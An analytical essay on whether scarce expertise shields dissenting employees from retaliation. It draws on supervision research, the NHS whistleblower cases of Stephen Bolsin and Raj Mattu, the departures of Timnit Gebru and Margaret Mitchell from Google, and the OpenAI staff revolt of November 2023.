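An insecure boss is a serious problem for an expert who dissents. A secure manager might be grateful for a warning from a highly competent subordinate, but one who already worries about losing power may see it as an attempt to take over.

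### When good performance protects

Several studies have found that supervisors are more abusive towards weak performers. Tariq and colleagues cite Tepper, Moss and Duffy (2011) in support. The usual explanation is that weak performers frustrate their supervisors and are of little use to them. Some of the abuse may be impulsive, but some may be a deliberate, if misguided, attempt to get better work out of the person.

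*Double Jeopardy* (2017), a study of 173 subordinates and 45 supervisors in Pakistan, suggests that good performance can make up for other vulnerabilities. Employees who saw the world as dangerous tended to be more submissive towards authority, and submissiveness was associated with reports of abuse only among the poorer performers.

Walter, Lam and colleagues (2015), in *Abusive supervision and subordinate performance*, tested when good performance protects subordinates from abuse, using a scenario experiment with 157 participants and a field study with 169. Weaker performers faced more abuse when the supervisor's own results depended on subordinates. How much the supervisor liked the subordinate did not change the link between performance and abuse. This suggests that good performers are protected because they are useful to the boss, and that being pleasant does not make up for weak performance.

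An expert can be valuable to an organisation without being protected from their immediate boss. A security researcher may save a company millions by finding flaws, while their manager is judged on how quickly products ship.

In *Moving from Abuse to Reconciliation*, Wee, Liao and colleagues (2017) applied Emerson's theory of dependence to bosses and subordinates. They distinguished four situations: both depend heavily on each other, neither depends much on the other, only the leader is dependent, or only the follower is. They expected abuse only in the last, where the leader can decide what happens to the follower and has little to lose by it.

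Their theory also covers what a subordinate can do about abuse. The subordinate can acquire a skill or information that the leader needs, or form an alliance with a colleague on whom the leader already relies, so that the leader has to deal with the two of them together. Wee and colleagues predicted that both approaches would make the leader more dependent on the subordinate, reduce later abuse and encourage the leader to repair the relationship. They tested the predictions in three rounds of surveys at a real estate company and replicated the results at a commercial bank.

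These results bear more directly on the protection argument than the studies of performance do, because scarcity is supposed to protect experts by making bosses depend on them. They also suggest that a scarce expert can protect other people. A boss can easily punish a junior analyst who signs a letter of objection alone, but has to be more careful if the only person who can run the system has signed it too. However, the evidence concerns everyday abuse, and a boss who depends on an employee for good results may react differently when the employee starts to threaten those results.

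Weak and outstanding employees may both suffer more abuse than average ones. The management scholar Elizabeth Campbell (2025), in a summary of her own research, reported that high performers face more abusive supervision than average performers. Tariq and colleagues looked for a curved relationship at the Chinese retailer and did not find one, though they thought it might appear in a sample where performance varied more widely. If the relationship is curved, fitting a straight line to the data could suggest that performance protects people and hide the abuse of a few exceptional employees at the top, where many scarce experts would be.

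### Leniency towards stars who break rules

Supervisors also judge the same kind of unethical behaviour more leniently when the employee performs well. *Above the Law?* (Campbell, Welsh and Wang, 2023) reports this finding from a study of 587 employees and their 124 supervisors at a large telecommunications company, and from experiments, including one with two samples of working adults. The explanation is motivated moral reasoning, in which people find reasons for a conclusion they want to reach. For example, a supervisor who needs a salesperson's revenue has a motive to decide that a false expense claim was not so bad.

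Whether the supervisors' moral judgements carried over into their promotion recommendations depended on the strength of their "bottom-line mentality", a fixation on results to the neglect of other concerns. Fehr, Baer and colleagues found a related pattern in *The role of moral decoupling*. Employees who committed unethical acts that benefited their employer received better performance evaluations only from supervisors who separated morality from performance.

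Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credit would predict some of this leniency, since successful people can depart from a group's rules with less penalty. The same leniency does not necessarily extend to dissent, though. Supervisors excuse productive rule-breakers to keep the benefits of their work. If a star engineer refuses to approve the company's most profitable product, the same concern for profit gives the supervisor a reason to judge the engineer harshly.

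Employers' tolerance of dissent from high performers may depend on how much the dissent costs them. Suppose that a trader earns a bank 500 a year. The bank still comes out ahead if it ignores 10 in false expenses or tolerates an objection that costs it 50. But if the trader threatens to report a practice that earns the bank 2,000, ending the practice to keep the trader happy would cost four times what the trader brings in. A manager who excused the expenses would have a strong financial motive to stop the report.

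Punishing the trader after the report has gone in may not recover any of the money, but a manager may still do it out of anger or to warn others. Shillamkwese and colleagues argued that supervisors use abuse to limit misbehaviour towards them, such as gossip or rudeness, and to signal that they will not tolerate it. A manager who feels publicly humiliated may see a report of wrongdoing in much the same way, even though reporting is not misbehaviour.

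Some research suggests that employers appreciate employees who speak up. Wellman and colleagues noted that earlier studies had linked "voice", the practice of raising concerns and suggestions at work, to better performance evaluations. They also cited research on punishment suggesting that a moral objection can reaffirm a group's values and win approval. But a good evaluation for suggesting a better production process does not show how a manager would respond to a demand to withdraw the product.

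An experiment adapted from the design of Campbell and colleagues could directly test whether leniency toward high performers extends to dissent. Participants would read about equally high-performing employees, some of whom break a rule to increase sales while others refuse to make a sale because they think the product is unsafe. If participants excused both groups, the leniency would extend to dissent. If they excused only the rule-breakers, it would be a reward for profit and would do little to protect an expert whose objection costs the employer money.

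In the studies by Tariq, Jensen and their colleagues, supervisors rated the employees' performance. In a real dispute, the person who writes the appraisal may be the manager whose decision the expert has criticised. That manager can give a high performer a poor appraisal, which weakens the expert's standing and gives the employer a pretext for dismissal. Scarcity is harder to undermine this way, because a poor appraisal does not produce anyone else who can do the work.

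## Hospital specialists who reported unsafe care

If scarcity protects anyone from retaliation, it should protect senior hospital doctors. They take more than ten years to train, many specialties are short of them, and they can usually judge the safety of care better than their managers can. In Britain, fully trained hospital specialists are called "consultants". Most work for the National Health Service (NHS), in which separate organisations called trusts run the hospitals.

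Two consultants, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin and the cardiologist Raj Mattu, warned that poor care was putting patients' lives at risk. Official bodies found in favour of both, but only after many years.

### Stephen Bolsin at Bristol

Bolsin became a consultant at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988. He later told the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, the public inquiry into children's heart surgery there, that the open-heart operations had worried him from early on. They took longer than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital, and children spent longer on bypass, with a machine doing the work of their heart and lungs. The unit's annual report for 1987 gave little sign of trouble, but Bolsin could see the problem because he knew how the Brompton did the same surgery.

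Bolsin collected data on the service, though he could not say when he had started. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Concerns 1990*, he agreed his memory for dates was not always reliable. Other consultants shared his concerns. In evidence quoted in the Inquiry's *Final Report*, Professor Farndon remembered informal "corridor conversations" about what Bolsin had told him, and said other colleagues had approached him with their own worries.

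*Learning from Bristol* (2001), the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's report on surgery between 1984 and 1995, concluded that Bolsin was right to persist. It also recommended legal protection for staff who reported concerns to a planned national agency for patient safety.

Bolsin described harm to his outside option, saying that his part in the affair had prevented him from finding another job in Britain. By 2001 he was head of anaesthesia at Geelong Hospital in Australia. His case offers no stated reason to test, because a hospital can turn down an applicant without a disciplinary hearing. Some trusts may have preferred other candidates, though his senior post in Australia makes it unlikely that he lacked the necessary skill. Trusts could also have shut him out without agreeing to do so, if each preferred to avoid a known whistleblower.

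### Raj Mattu at Coventry

Mattu became a consultant cardiologist in Coventry in 1998. Ashfords' *Sacked cardiologist who blew whistle on overcrowding at hospital wins employment case*, written by his solicitors, describes his objection to a cost-cutting policy that put five beds in bays designed for four. He and two senior nurses filed a serious incident report after a 35-year-old patient died in an overcrowded bay, where staff could not reach him with resuscitation equipment.

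In September 2001 Mattu appeared on the BBC, and senior managers responded by publicly claiming there was no evidence of the incident. That year the consultants in his department unanimously declared no confidence in their clinical director. They elected Mattu as the replacement, but the chief executive refused to appoint him. His expertise had won him his colleagues' support but gave him no leverage over the chief executive.

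Five months after Mattu went public, the trust suspended him over allegations that he had bullied a junior doctor. According to the Court of Appeal's *Mattu v The University Hospitals of Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust* (2012), the suspension lasted from 2002 until July 2007, and the disciplinary process ended in a six-month first warning. The trust also sent more than 200 allegations to the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, and the GMC rejected all of them.

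After five years away from patients, Mattu needed retraining. He wanted it to include six months of research training, possibly in the United States, but the trust's medical director wanted him back in the clinic first. Mattu refused six times to sign the trust's plan. The trust then brought three charges: that he had disobeyed reasonable instructions and become "unmanageable", that he had leaked confidential information or made false allegations to the press, and that he had exaggerated an illness. The chief executive dismissed him without notice in November 2010, after a hearing that Mattu did not attend. Ashfords says he was in hospital at the time.

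An employment tribunal ruled in April 2014 that the dismissal was unfair and that the trust had mistreated Mattu in many ways because of his whistleblowing, including through remarks by senior managers that they intended to "get rid" of him. But 3PB (2016), the barristers' chambers that represented him, said the tribunal had linked the dismissal itself to his disability, for which the trust had failed to make reasonable adjustments. The tribunal rejected his claim of race discrimination, according to the law firm Machins.

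Mattu's compensation, settled in February 2016, was £1.22 million. Neither law firm's account of the award mentions a later medical post. In 2012 the Court of Appeal thought he could still work in private practice, and noted that there was no evidence that another NHS trust had turned him down.

### When a dismissal is unfair but not retaliation

British tribunals treat fairness and retaliation as separate questions. A dismissal is unfair if the employer did not follow a reasonable procedure or made a decision no reasonable employer would have made. To find retaliation, the tribunal must decide that the reason for the dismissal was a "protected disclosure", the legal term for a report of wrongdoing that qualifies for protection. A doctor can therefore win an unfair dismissal case without proving retaliation.

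That happened in the Employment Tribunal's *Dr C D'Arrigo v Dorset County Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2018), in which the doctor won his unfair dismissal claim but lost both whistleblowing claims. Employment Cases Update's *University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust v Reuser* describes a similar result for an eye surgeon in Birmingham, but an appeal tribunal later upheld his challenge to the whistleblowing part of the decision.

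The Employment Tribunal made a clearer finding in *Dr Susan Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025). It unanimously treated Gilby's resignation as a dismissal and held that the dismissal was unfair because of her protected disclosures. It also found that the trust and a second respondent had subjected her to detriments for making them. Gilby had been the trust's chief executive, so her case concerns rank more than clinical scarcity. It is at least consistent with the survey of the military base, where power made no significant difference to how much retaliation women reported.

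### A national shortage and one hospital's needs

A hospital can manage without one of its cardiologists even when the country is desperately short of them. The replacement cost includes only the hospital's own losses, and much of the damage may fall on other people. Suppose a hospital has eight cardiologists who each see 1,000 patients a year. If it suspends one and the other seven each see 50 more patients, they absorb 350 of the suspended doctor's 1,000. The remaining 650 wait longer or travel elsewhere. That is a serious loss to the public, but the hospital may pay little more than overtime and the suspended doctor's salary.

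The Coventry trust went without Mattu's work as a consultant cardiologist for more than eight years, from his suspension to his dismissal. According to Machins, it paid him in full while he was suspended and treating none of its patients. Machins put the total bill at £2.5 million, including tax, but the compensation became due fourteen years after the suspension began, so it may have had little influence on the managers who suspended him.

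A hospital may also care more about its reputation than about keeping any one specialist. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the independent Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015) into how the NHS treats staff who raise concerns, wrote that the service's political importance often creates intense pressure to emphasise its achievements, sometimes at the expense of admitting its problems. A claim that overcrowding killed a patient is more likely to make the national news than a vacancy for a cardiologist, and the claim is more damaging when a cardiologist makes it.

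Scarcity can also protect the person a whistleblower accuses. At Bristol, the surgeons whose operations worried Bolsin were probably harder to replace than he was, because few people can operate on children's hearts and the hospital could not offer the service without them. Managers who need both the whistleblower and the accused may side with the one whose loss would harm the hospital more.

### A profession with one main employer

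A doctor who leaves one trust will usually apply to another. Francis wrote that the trusts are independent in theory, but that the NHS can in effect act as a monopoly when it excludes someone from employment. A contentious departure can harm later applications even if the new employer does not know all the facts. The law at the time did not protect known whistleblowers from discrimination when they applied for jobs, so Francis recommended a scheme to help them find work in the NHS.

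John Hendy, Mattu's barrister in the Court of Appeal, had made the same point in an earlier case about a trainee doctor, arguing that the NHS was "to all intents and purposes, a single employer for the whole country". A dismissed doctor has to declare the dismissal on each new job application, and employers can circulate "alert letters" warning other NHS bodies not to hire a doctor they consider a danger to patients. Trainees are in the weakest position, because they cannot complete their training in the private sector.

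In Mattu's case, the Court of Appeal rejected the legal argument that Hendy built on this, because a trust that dismisses a doctor does not take away the doctor's right to practise. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton contrasted a junior doctor looking for work during a surplus with an eminent consultant "who would be snapped up by any other NHS Trust". His contrast illustrates the argument that scarcity protects experts, since a shortage gives other employers a reason to overlook a dispute.

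Lord Justice Elias accepted that the stigma of dismissal makes some people effectively unemployable, but he thought Mattu could still find work because nobody had questioned his professional competence. If he was right, a scarce doctor's prospects depend heavily on the stated reason for the dismissal. Another hospital may risk hiring a cardiologist who quarrelled with his managers, but it will not want one whom a former employer has called unsafe. Bolsin's experience suggests that a shortage may help a doctor more abroad, where employers have less to do with the original dispute.

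### Investigations as a sanction

Hospitals need the power to remove a dangerous doctor from patient care before they have established all the facts. This makes an investigation an effective form of retaliation, because the employer can take a critic off the wards immediately, without proof, and present the decision as a precaution. Even if the doctor is eventually cleared, months or years of lost work will already have done much of the harm.

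A long suspension can also make an expert less valuable, because clinical skills fade without practice. Mattu's suspension weakened the skills that made him hard to replace and left him needing clinical retraining, of which he had completed only about 80% by November 2010. The need for retraining led to the dispute over which the trust dismissed him.

How an employer classifies a charge can determine who judges the doctor. Mattu's contract required the disciplinary panel to include a medically qualified person from outside the trust if the case involved professional conduct. The trust classified his refusal to sign the retraining plan as a management matter, so its chief executive heard the case without a doctor on the panel. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with that classification.

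The third judge, Sir Stephen Sedley, thought that the trust had avoided medical scrutiny by the way it worded the charge. He warned that this approach would let a trust charge a junior doctor with insubordination for objecting to a procedure on ethical grounds, without any doctor having to hear the case. This is a particular danger for experts, because a panel of administrators can decide whether a letter was rude but may be unable to tell whether its warning was correct.

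Restrictions on a doctor's work raise similar problems. In *Chatterjee v Newcastle*, the hospital put a doctor who had already made protected whistleblowing disclosures on restricted duties while it investigated colleagues' complaints about his conduct. A tribunal rejected his claim that the investigation was retaliation, but the appeal tribunal held that the first tribunal had not properly analysed its own findings about the employer's behaviour.

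Francis recommended that trusts establish the facts about a concern before considering any disciplinary action connected with it. He would allow suspension only where there was a risk to safety, a concern about crime or a danger of someone tampering with evidence, and only after the trust had tried to move the person to other work. Cathy James, who ran the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that whistleblowers in the health sector faced longer investigations and more formal sanctions than those in other sectors.

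### Doctors compared with other staff

More than 19,500 people answered the staff surveys for Francis's review. *NHS whistleblowers ignored, bullied and intimidated, inquiry finds*, News Sniffer's copy of a press report, quotes an interview in which he said that about 30% of those who had raised a concern felt unsafe afterwards. Another 18% of staff said they would not speak out because they did not trust the system, and 15% feared victimisation. These figures measure fear rather than what employers did, and they combine all occupations, so they do not show whether consultants felt safer than nurses or porters.

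In the review, Francis identified locums (temporary doctors) and agency workers, students and trainees, staff from ethnic minorities, and people working in primary care as particularly vulnerable. He did not include permanent hospital consultants as a group. A locum consultant may be as skilled as a permanent one, and trusts often hire locums because they cannot fill a post. This evidence is indirect, but if locums are still more vulnerable, job security probably protects doctors more than scarcity does.

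Ethnicity can affect how staff are treated, whatever their seniority. Francis described a perception that ethnic minority staff who raised concerns were more likely to be referred to their professional regulator and to receive harsher sanctions, according to the copy of the review circulated by the HCPC, a health professions regulator.

### Unrepresentative cases and genuine complaints

The cases of Bolsin and Mattu show that a trust can punish a scarce specialist severely, but not how often this happens. Both cases are well known because so much went wrong. Francis noted that NHS staff raise concerns every day and that managers resolve many of them. If a cardiologist persuades a manager to remove a fifth bed, the matter does not reach the Court of Appeal. Most of the 600 or so people who wrote to the review described bad experiences, but like Rothschild's helpline callers, they had chosen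 to come forward. Some serious cases are also hidden, because doctors who leave quietly may sign settlements with confidentiality clauses.

Some complaints about whistleblowers are also justified, since a doctor can be right about overcrowded wards and still bully a junior colleague. Employers told Francis that some staff raised concerns to avoid action over their own performance. He accepted that this might happen but did not believe it could explain every case, and he pointed out that a warning about patient safety may be valid whatever the motive.

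In *Dr Marianthi Gkreka v University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), the Employment Tribunal unanimously dismissed a doctor's complaints of retaliation. Losing such a case does not show that a doctor was wrong about patient safety or bad at the job. In *Mr M Pitman v Hampshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust*, the tribunal explained that it would decide whether seven alleged disclosures qualified for protection and whether any of thirteen alleged detriments resulted from them, but would not assess the claimant's clinical abilities.

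The trust's case against Mattu also had some basis. Its investigator found many of his letters condescending and disrespectful, and a three-person appeal panel from other trusts considered the dismissal reasonable. But the panel had to accept the chief executive's findings of fact, whereas the employment tribunal heard more than 20 of the trust's witnesses before it ruled in Mattu's favour. He also wrote the letters after his five-year suspension, so the trust's treatment of him may have caused some of the behaviour for which it dismissed him.

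## How Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google

Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months, even though a company that punishes AI researchers risks losing them to rivals. Unlike hospital doctors in Britain, who have one main employer, AI researchers can choose among several large companies. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute about a research paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

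### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but their own team was not invited. Simonite (2021) reported in the Wired article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru began a paper that month on the models' risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

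*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reviewed earlier studies of the energy needed to train large language models and of the biases in their training text, which is too large to check properly. It contained no new experiments. Its examples included BERT, which Google had built into its search engine, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. One academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

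Google approved the paper internally, and its authors submitted it to a conference. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it to Gebru without giving her a copy. According to Gebru's notes, the objections included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems described.

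Gebru replied with six pages of questions and explanations. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded only by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off.

### Resignation or dismissal

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her departure would not destabilise her team.

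The second email went to an internal mailing list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the full text. In it, Gebru described the order to retract the paper, told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google.

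Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru learned of this when one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

Dean gave Google's account in an email to employees, which Platformer also printed. He said that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. According to Dean, reviewers then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the identity of everyone consulted, and had said she would otherwise work on an end date, so Google accepted her resignation.

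Both sides agree that Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions. She proposed to go later, but Kacholia ended her employment immediately, citing the message to the mailing list. Vice wrote that California law treats employees as fired if they give a leaving date and the employer then terminates them at once. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule as stated doesn't quite fit her case. But Bengio, her direct manager, knew of no resignation, which is odd if she had resigned.

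### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had founded the team in 2017 and recruited Gebru to co-lead it. After Gebru left, Mitchell publicly criticised Google and ran an automated script on her work email. Simonite's sources said she was retrieving her notes on discriminatory incidents. In January 2021 Google locked her account. The company said in Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that its security system had detected an account sending thousands of files to several external accounts.

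Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company alleged that she had violated its code of conduct and security policies multiple times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google also said that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

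Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* reported that on the day she lost access to her email, she wrote a long memo condemning Google's treatment of Gebru. If the system locked her account automatically, as Google said, the memo probably did not cause the lock. Managers still had to decide what to do about the files, and by then they knew her views.

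Both descriptions of the files could be accurate, because notes on colleagues' behaviour may be evidence of discrimination and also contain those colleagues' private data. Google had a legitimate interest in preventing large transfers of documents. Judging whether it also retaliated would require knowing how it treated employees who moved similar files but had not criticised it. OpenAI's later dismissals of researchers over their handling of information raise the same difficulty.

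### How scarce the two researchers were

Few people could match Gebru's standing in her field. In 2018, she and the researcher Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis services identified white men's gender almost perfectly but were highly inaccurate for Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. She and Mitchell helped develop "model cards", which describe where an AI system performs well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them. Dean gave Gebru a glowing annual review in October 2020. Both women had recently become staff research scientists, a rank that Mitchell had thought offered some job security.

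Gebru and Mitchell were also effective recruiters. Gebru told Simonite that many of the dozen or so people on the team would not otherwise have been at Google, or perhaps even in the technology industry. When the team advertised for social scientists, it received 300 applications and hired two people. Google might struggle to find another researcher like Gebru, but it evidently had plenty of candidates for more junior posts.

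The team had little connection to Google's revenue. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product groups herself because the company did not regularly assign engineers to such work. Her team also helped persuade Google to restrict its face-recognition service, which ceded possible sales to Microsoft and Amazon. Search, by contrast, brought in $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, according to Vice. No important product would stop working if Gebru and Mitchell left, but in their paper they questioned a technology Google already used in search. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising.

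Gebru was useful to Google's reputation. Outlook India wrote that she had helped the company look as though it promoted Black computer scientists and questioned harmful uses of AI. VentureBeat noted that she had appeared in Google's promotional material as recently as May 2020. Reputational value protects a dissenter only weakly, because an expert who publicly criticises the company stops improving its image.

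Gebru's standing may have helped her in earlier disputes. When she complained that a less experienced man had joined at a more senior level, Dean looked into it and Google promoted her. But those earlier complaints didn't threaten a product. Gebru also credited Bengio with shielding the team, and said that other leaders made trouble for him for doing so. In December 2020 they bypassed him. An expert who relies on one sympathetic manager is vulnerable when people above that manager make the decision.

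Both women said Google had also used quieter sanctions, with colleagues leaving them out of meetings and email threads and denying them credit for their work. Mitchell also complained that unfair performance reviews had held back her promotion. Gebru expected more of this treatment, and told MIT Technology Review that she thought the company might make her "miserable enough to leave". The earlier worked example also predicted sidelining for a star. Her exit was sudden instead, perhaps because Google considered her easier to replace than her reputation suggested, or because its managers misjudged how much publicity it would attract.

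### The protest and Google's response

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outside supporters had signed a petition that described Gebru's dismissal as retaliation and research censorship. Her team demanded an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive. A leading conference on fairness in AI dropped the company as a sponsor, and the academic Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 research grant from Google.

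Far fewer employees resigned than signed the petition. KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit* named David Baker, an engineering director who had been there for more than 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer. Bengio left for Apple after working on AI at Google for 14 years. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many skilled staff an employer will lose. Other employees organised instead, and some cited Gebru's treatment as a reason for forming a union at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

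Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit in February 2021 without publishing the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. Google tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals and promised a simpler process for publishing research. According to KTVZ, human resources staff would review sensitive departures, and the company would more than double its employee retention staff.

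The changes gave researchers little new independence. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Before the changes, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had complained that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's own technology. Gebru had asked for a more transparent review process, but the protest seems to have led Google to control the process more tightly.

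Google also quickly replaced the leadership. Grant and Bass (2021) reported that it had centralised its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had been working on site reliability and would report to Dean. Croak was a prominent engineer, but Axios noted that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. She may not have been able to do Gebru's research, but Google needed someone to manage the teams, which many more people could do.

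### Testing the procedural explanation

Dean's complaint about late notice has some basis, since the authors did not allow the two weeks that he said Google required. But according to Vice, they submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it the next day. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that supported Gebru, published data showing that 41% of such approvals came after the deadline. If the group's figures are right, missing the two-week limit was common.

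The complaint about missing citations is a weak reason to withdraw the paper, because authors can normally add references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The published version, which Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* cites, lists Gebru alongside "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Gebru's conduct explains her departure better than the review rules do. A Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain technical topics for fear of an argument with her. Google said that managers had withheld details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it inside the company. Mitchell and three other employees had also worked on the paper, but in December the company ended only Gebru's employment, so writing the paper was evidently not enough for someone to lose their job.

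Google ordered the paper withdrawn before Gebru set her conditions or wrote to the mailing list, so the order can't have been a response to either. Most likely, objections to the paper led to the order, and Gebru's resistance to the order led to her removal. Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper or why managers reacted so abruptly.

This explanation does not clear Google of retaliation, because Gebru's message was itself dissent, criticising how the company treated women and Black employees and how it reviewed research. If Google removed her for sending it, the company harmed her for dissenting, whatever it thought of the paper. Google could reply that a manager who tells staff to stop working on company programmes is failing at her job. In that case, being a manager made her more vulnerable, because Google could hold her to a standard it might not have applied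 to an ordinary researcher.

### Recovery after dismissal

The week after she left Google, Gebru spoke at workshops at NeurIPS, the largest annual AI research conference. By June 2021 she had received job offers, but she could not imagine returning to the industry soon and was raising money for an independent institute. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) opened that December, according to BNN Bloomberg. Two members of her old team left Google to join it in February 2022 and published their farewell letters in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and became its chief ethics scientist.

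Fame didn't prevent Gebru or Mitchell from losing her job, but it probably limited what each lost afterwards. Funders and employers already knew their work, and unlike Stephen Bolsin, neither had to leave the country to continue her career. The dispute also made both of them better known, so the dismissals themselves may have added to the reputation that helped them recover.

Gebru and Mitchell may not have fully recovered. Simonite noted that jobs in AI ethics outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less, and that few institutions had the data and computing power to match corporate research. Gebru and Mitchell had technical training and established names to help them. The sociologists and anthropologists they had brought into the team would have found it harder to leave, since outside jobs were scarcest for people without a doctorate in computer science.

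Having good job options elsewhere may even have made Gebru's departure more likely. An expert who can easily find another job is more willing to set conditions for staying, and Google treated Gebru's conditions as a resignation. A researcher with fewer options might have withdrawn the paper and kept the job.

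## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 and the bargaining power of AI researchers

Thousands of people signed the petition for Timnit Gebru, but few of them resigned from Google. Three years later, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign over the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board gave in within five days. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, whose expertise was among the scarcest in the field, had voted to dismiss Altman. He left the company six months after the revolt.

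### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), a report on the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The board said in a statement published by OpenAI that it no longer had confidence in Altman's ability to lead. Brockman, the director of research Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers resigned the same day.

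The directors relied partly on a 52-page memo by Sutskever, which accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. In testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked for the memo and that he thought Altman should be dismissed. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would make the discussions disappear. Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

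Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. By the morning after the dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary to take in Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). When talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring both men.

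On Monday, staff began circulating a letter in which they demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman, and said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gave an early count of more than 500 signatures. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

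The board reinstated Altman later that week. Sutskever voted for his return, which he described at the trial as a "Hail Mary" to save the company. Courthouse News reported that three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. In a memo published by OpenAI, Altman told employees that the company had not lost any of them. Pachocki and the two researchers who had resigned with him had already returned.

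### Why the threat worked

A mass resignation does far more damage than the same number of separate ones, because colleagues can usually cover for one person. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally productive researchers, and each of them can take on 10% more work if necessary. If *k* researchers leave, the lost work, measured in researchers, is

*k* − 0.1 × (100 − *k*)

or zero when the remaining staff can cover everything. The laboratory loses nothing if five people leave, but it loses the work of 45 if 50 leave and of almost 97 if 97 leave. The example leaves out scarcity. If nobody else can do a particular researcher's work, even one departure is costly. But most of the 747 signatories did not need to be irreplaceable, because together they were the people who would have covered for one another and trained any successors.

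Signing also became safer as more people did it. The board might have frightened other employees by punishing the first ten signatories, but it could not have punished 97% of the workforce and kept the company running. The signatories said only that they "may choose to resign", so nobody had to leave before seeing what the others did.

A whole staff usually cannot leave together because few employers can hire 770 people at once, but Microsoft's offer removed that obstacle. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the supercomputers to run it, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also recruiting OpenAI staff, but Salesforce could not have offered the same continuity. According to California Insider's *Microsoft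 CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible and gave Altman leverage.

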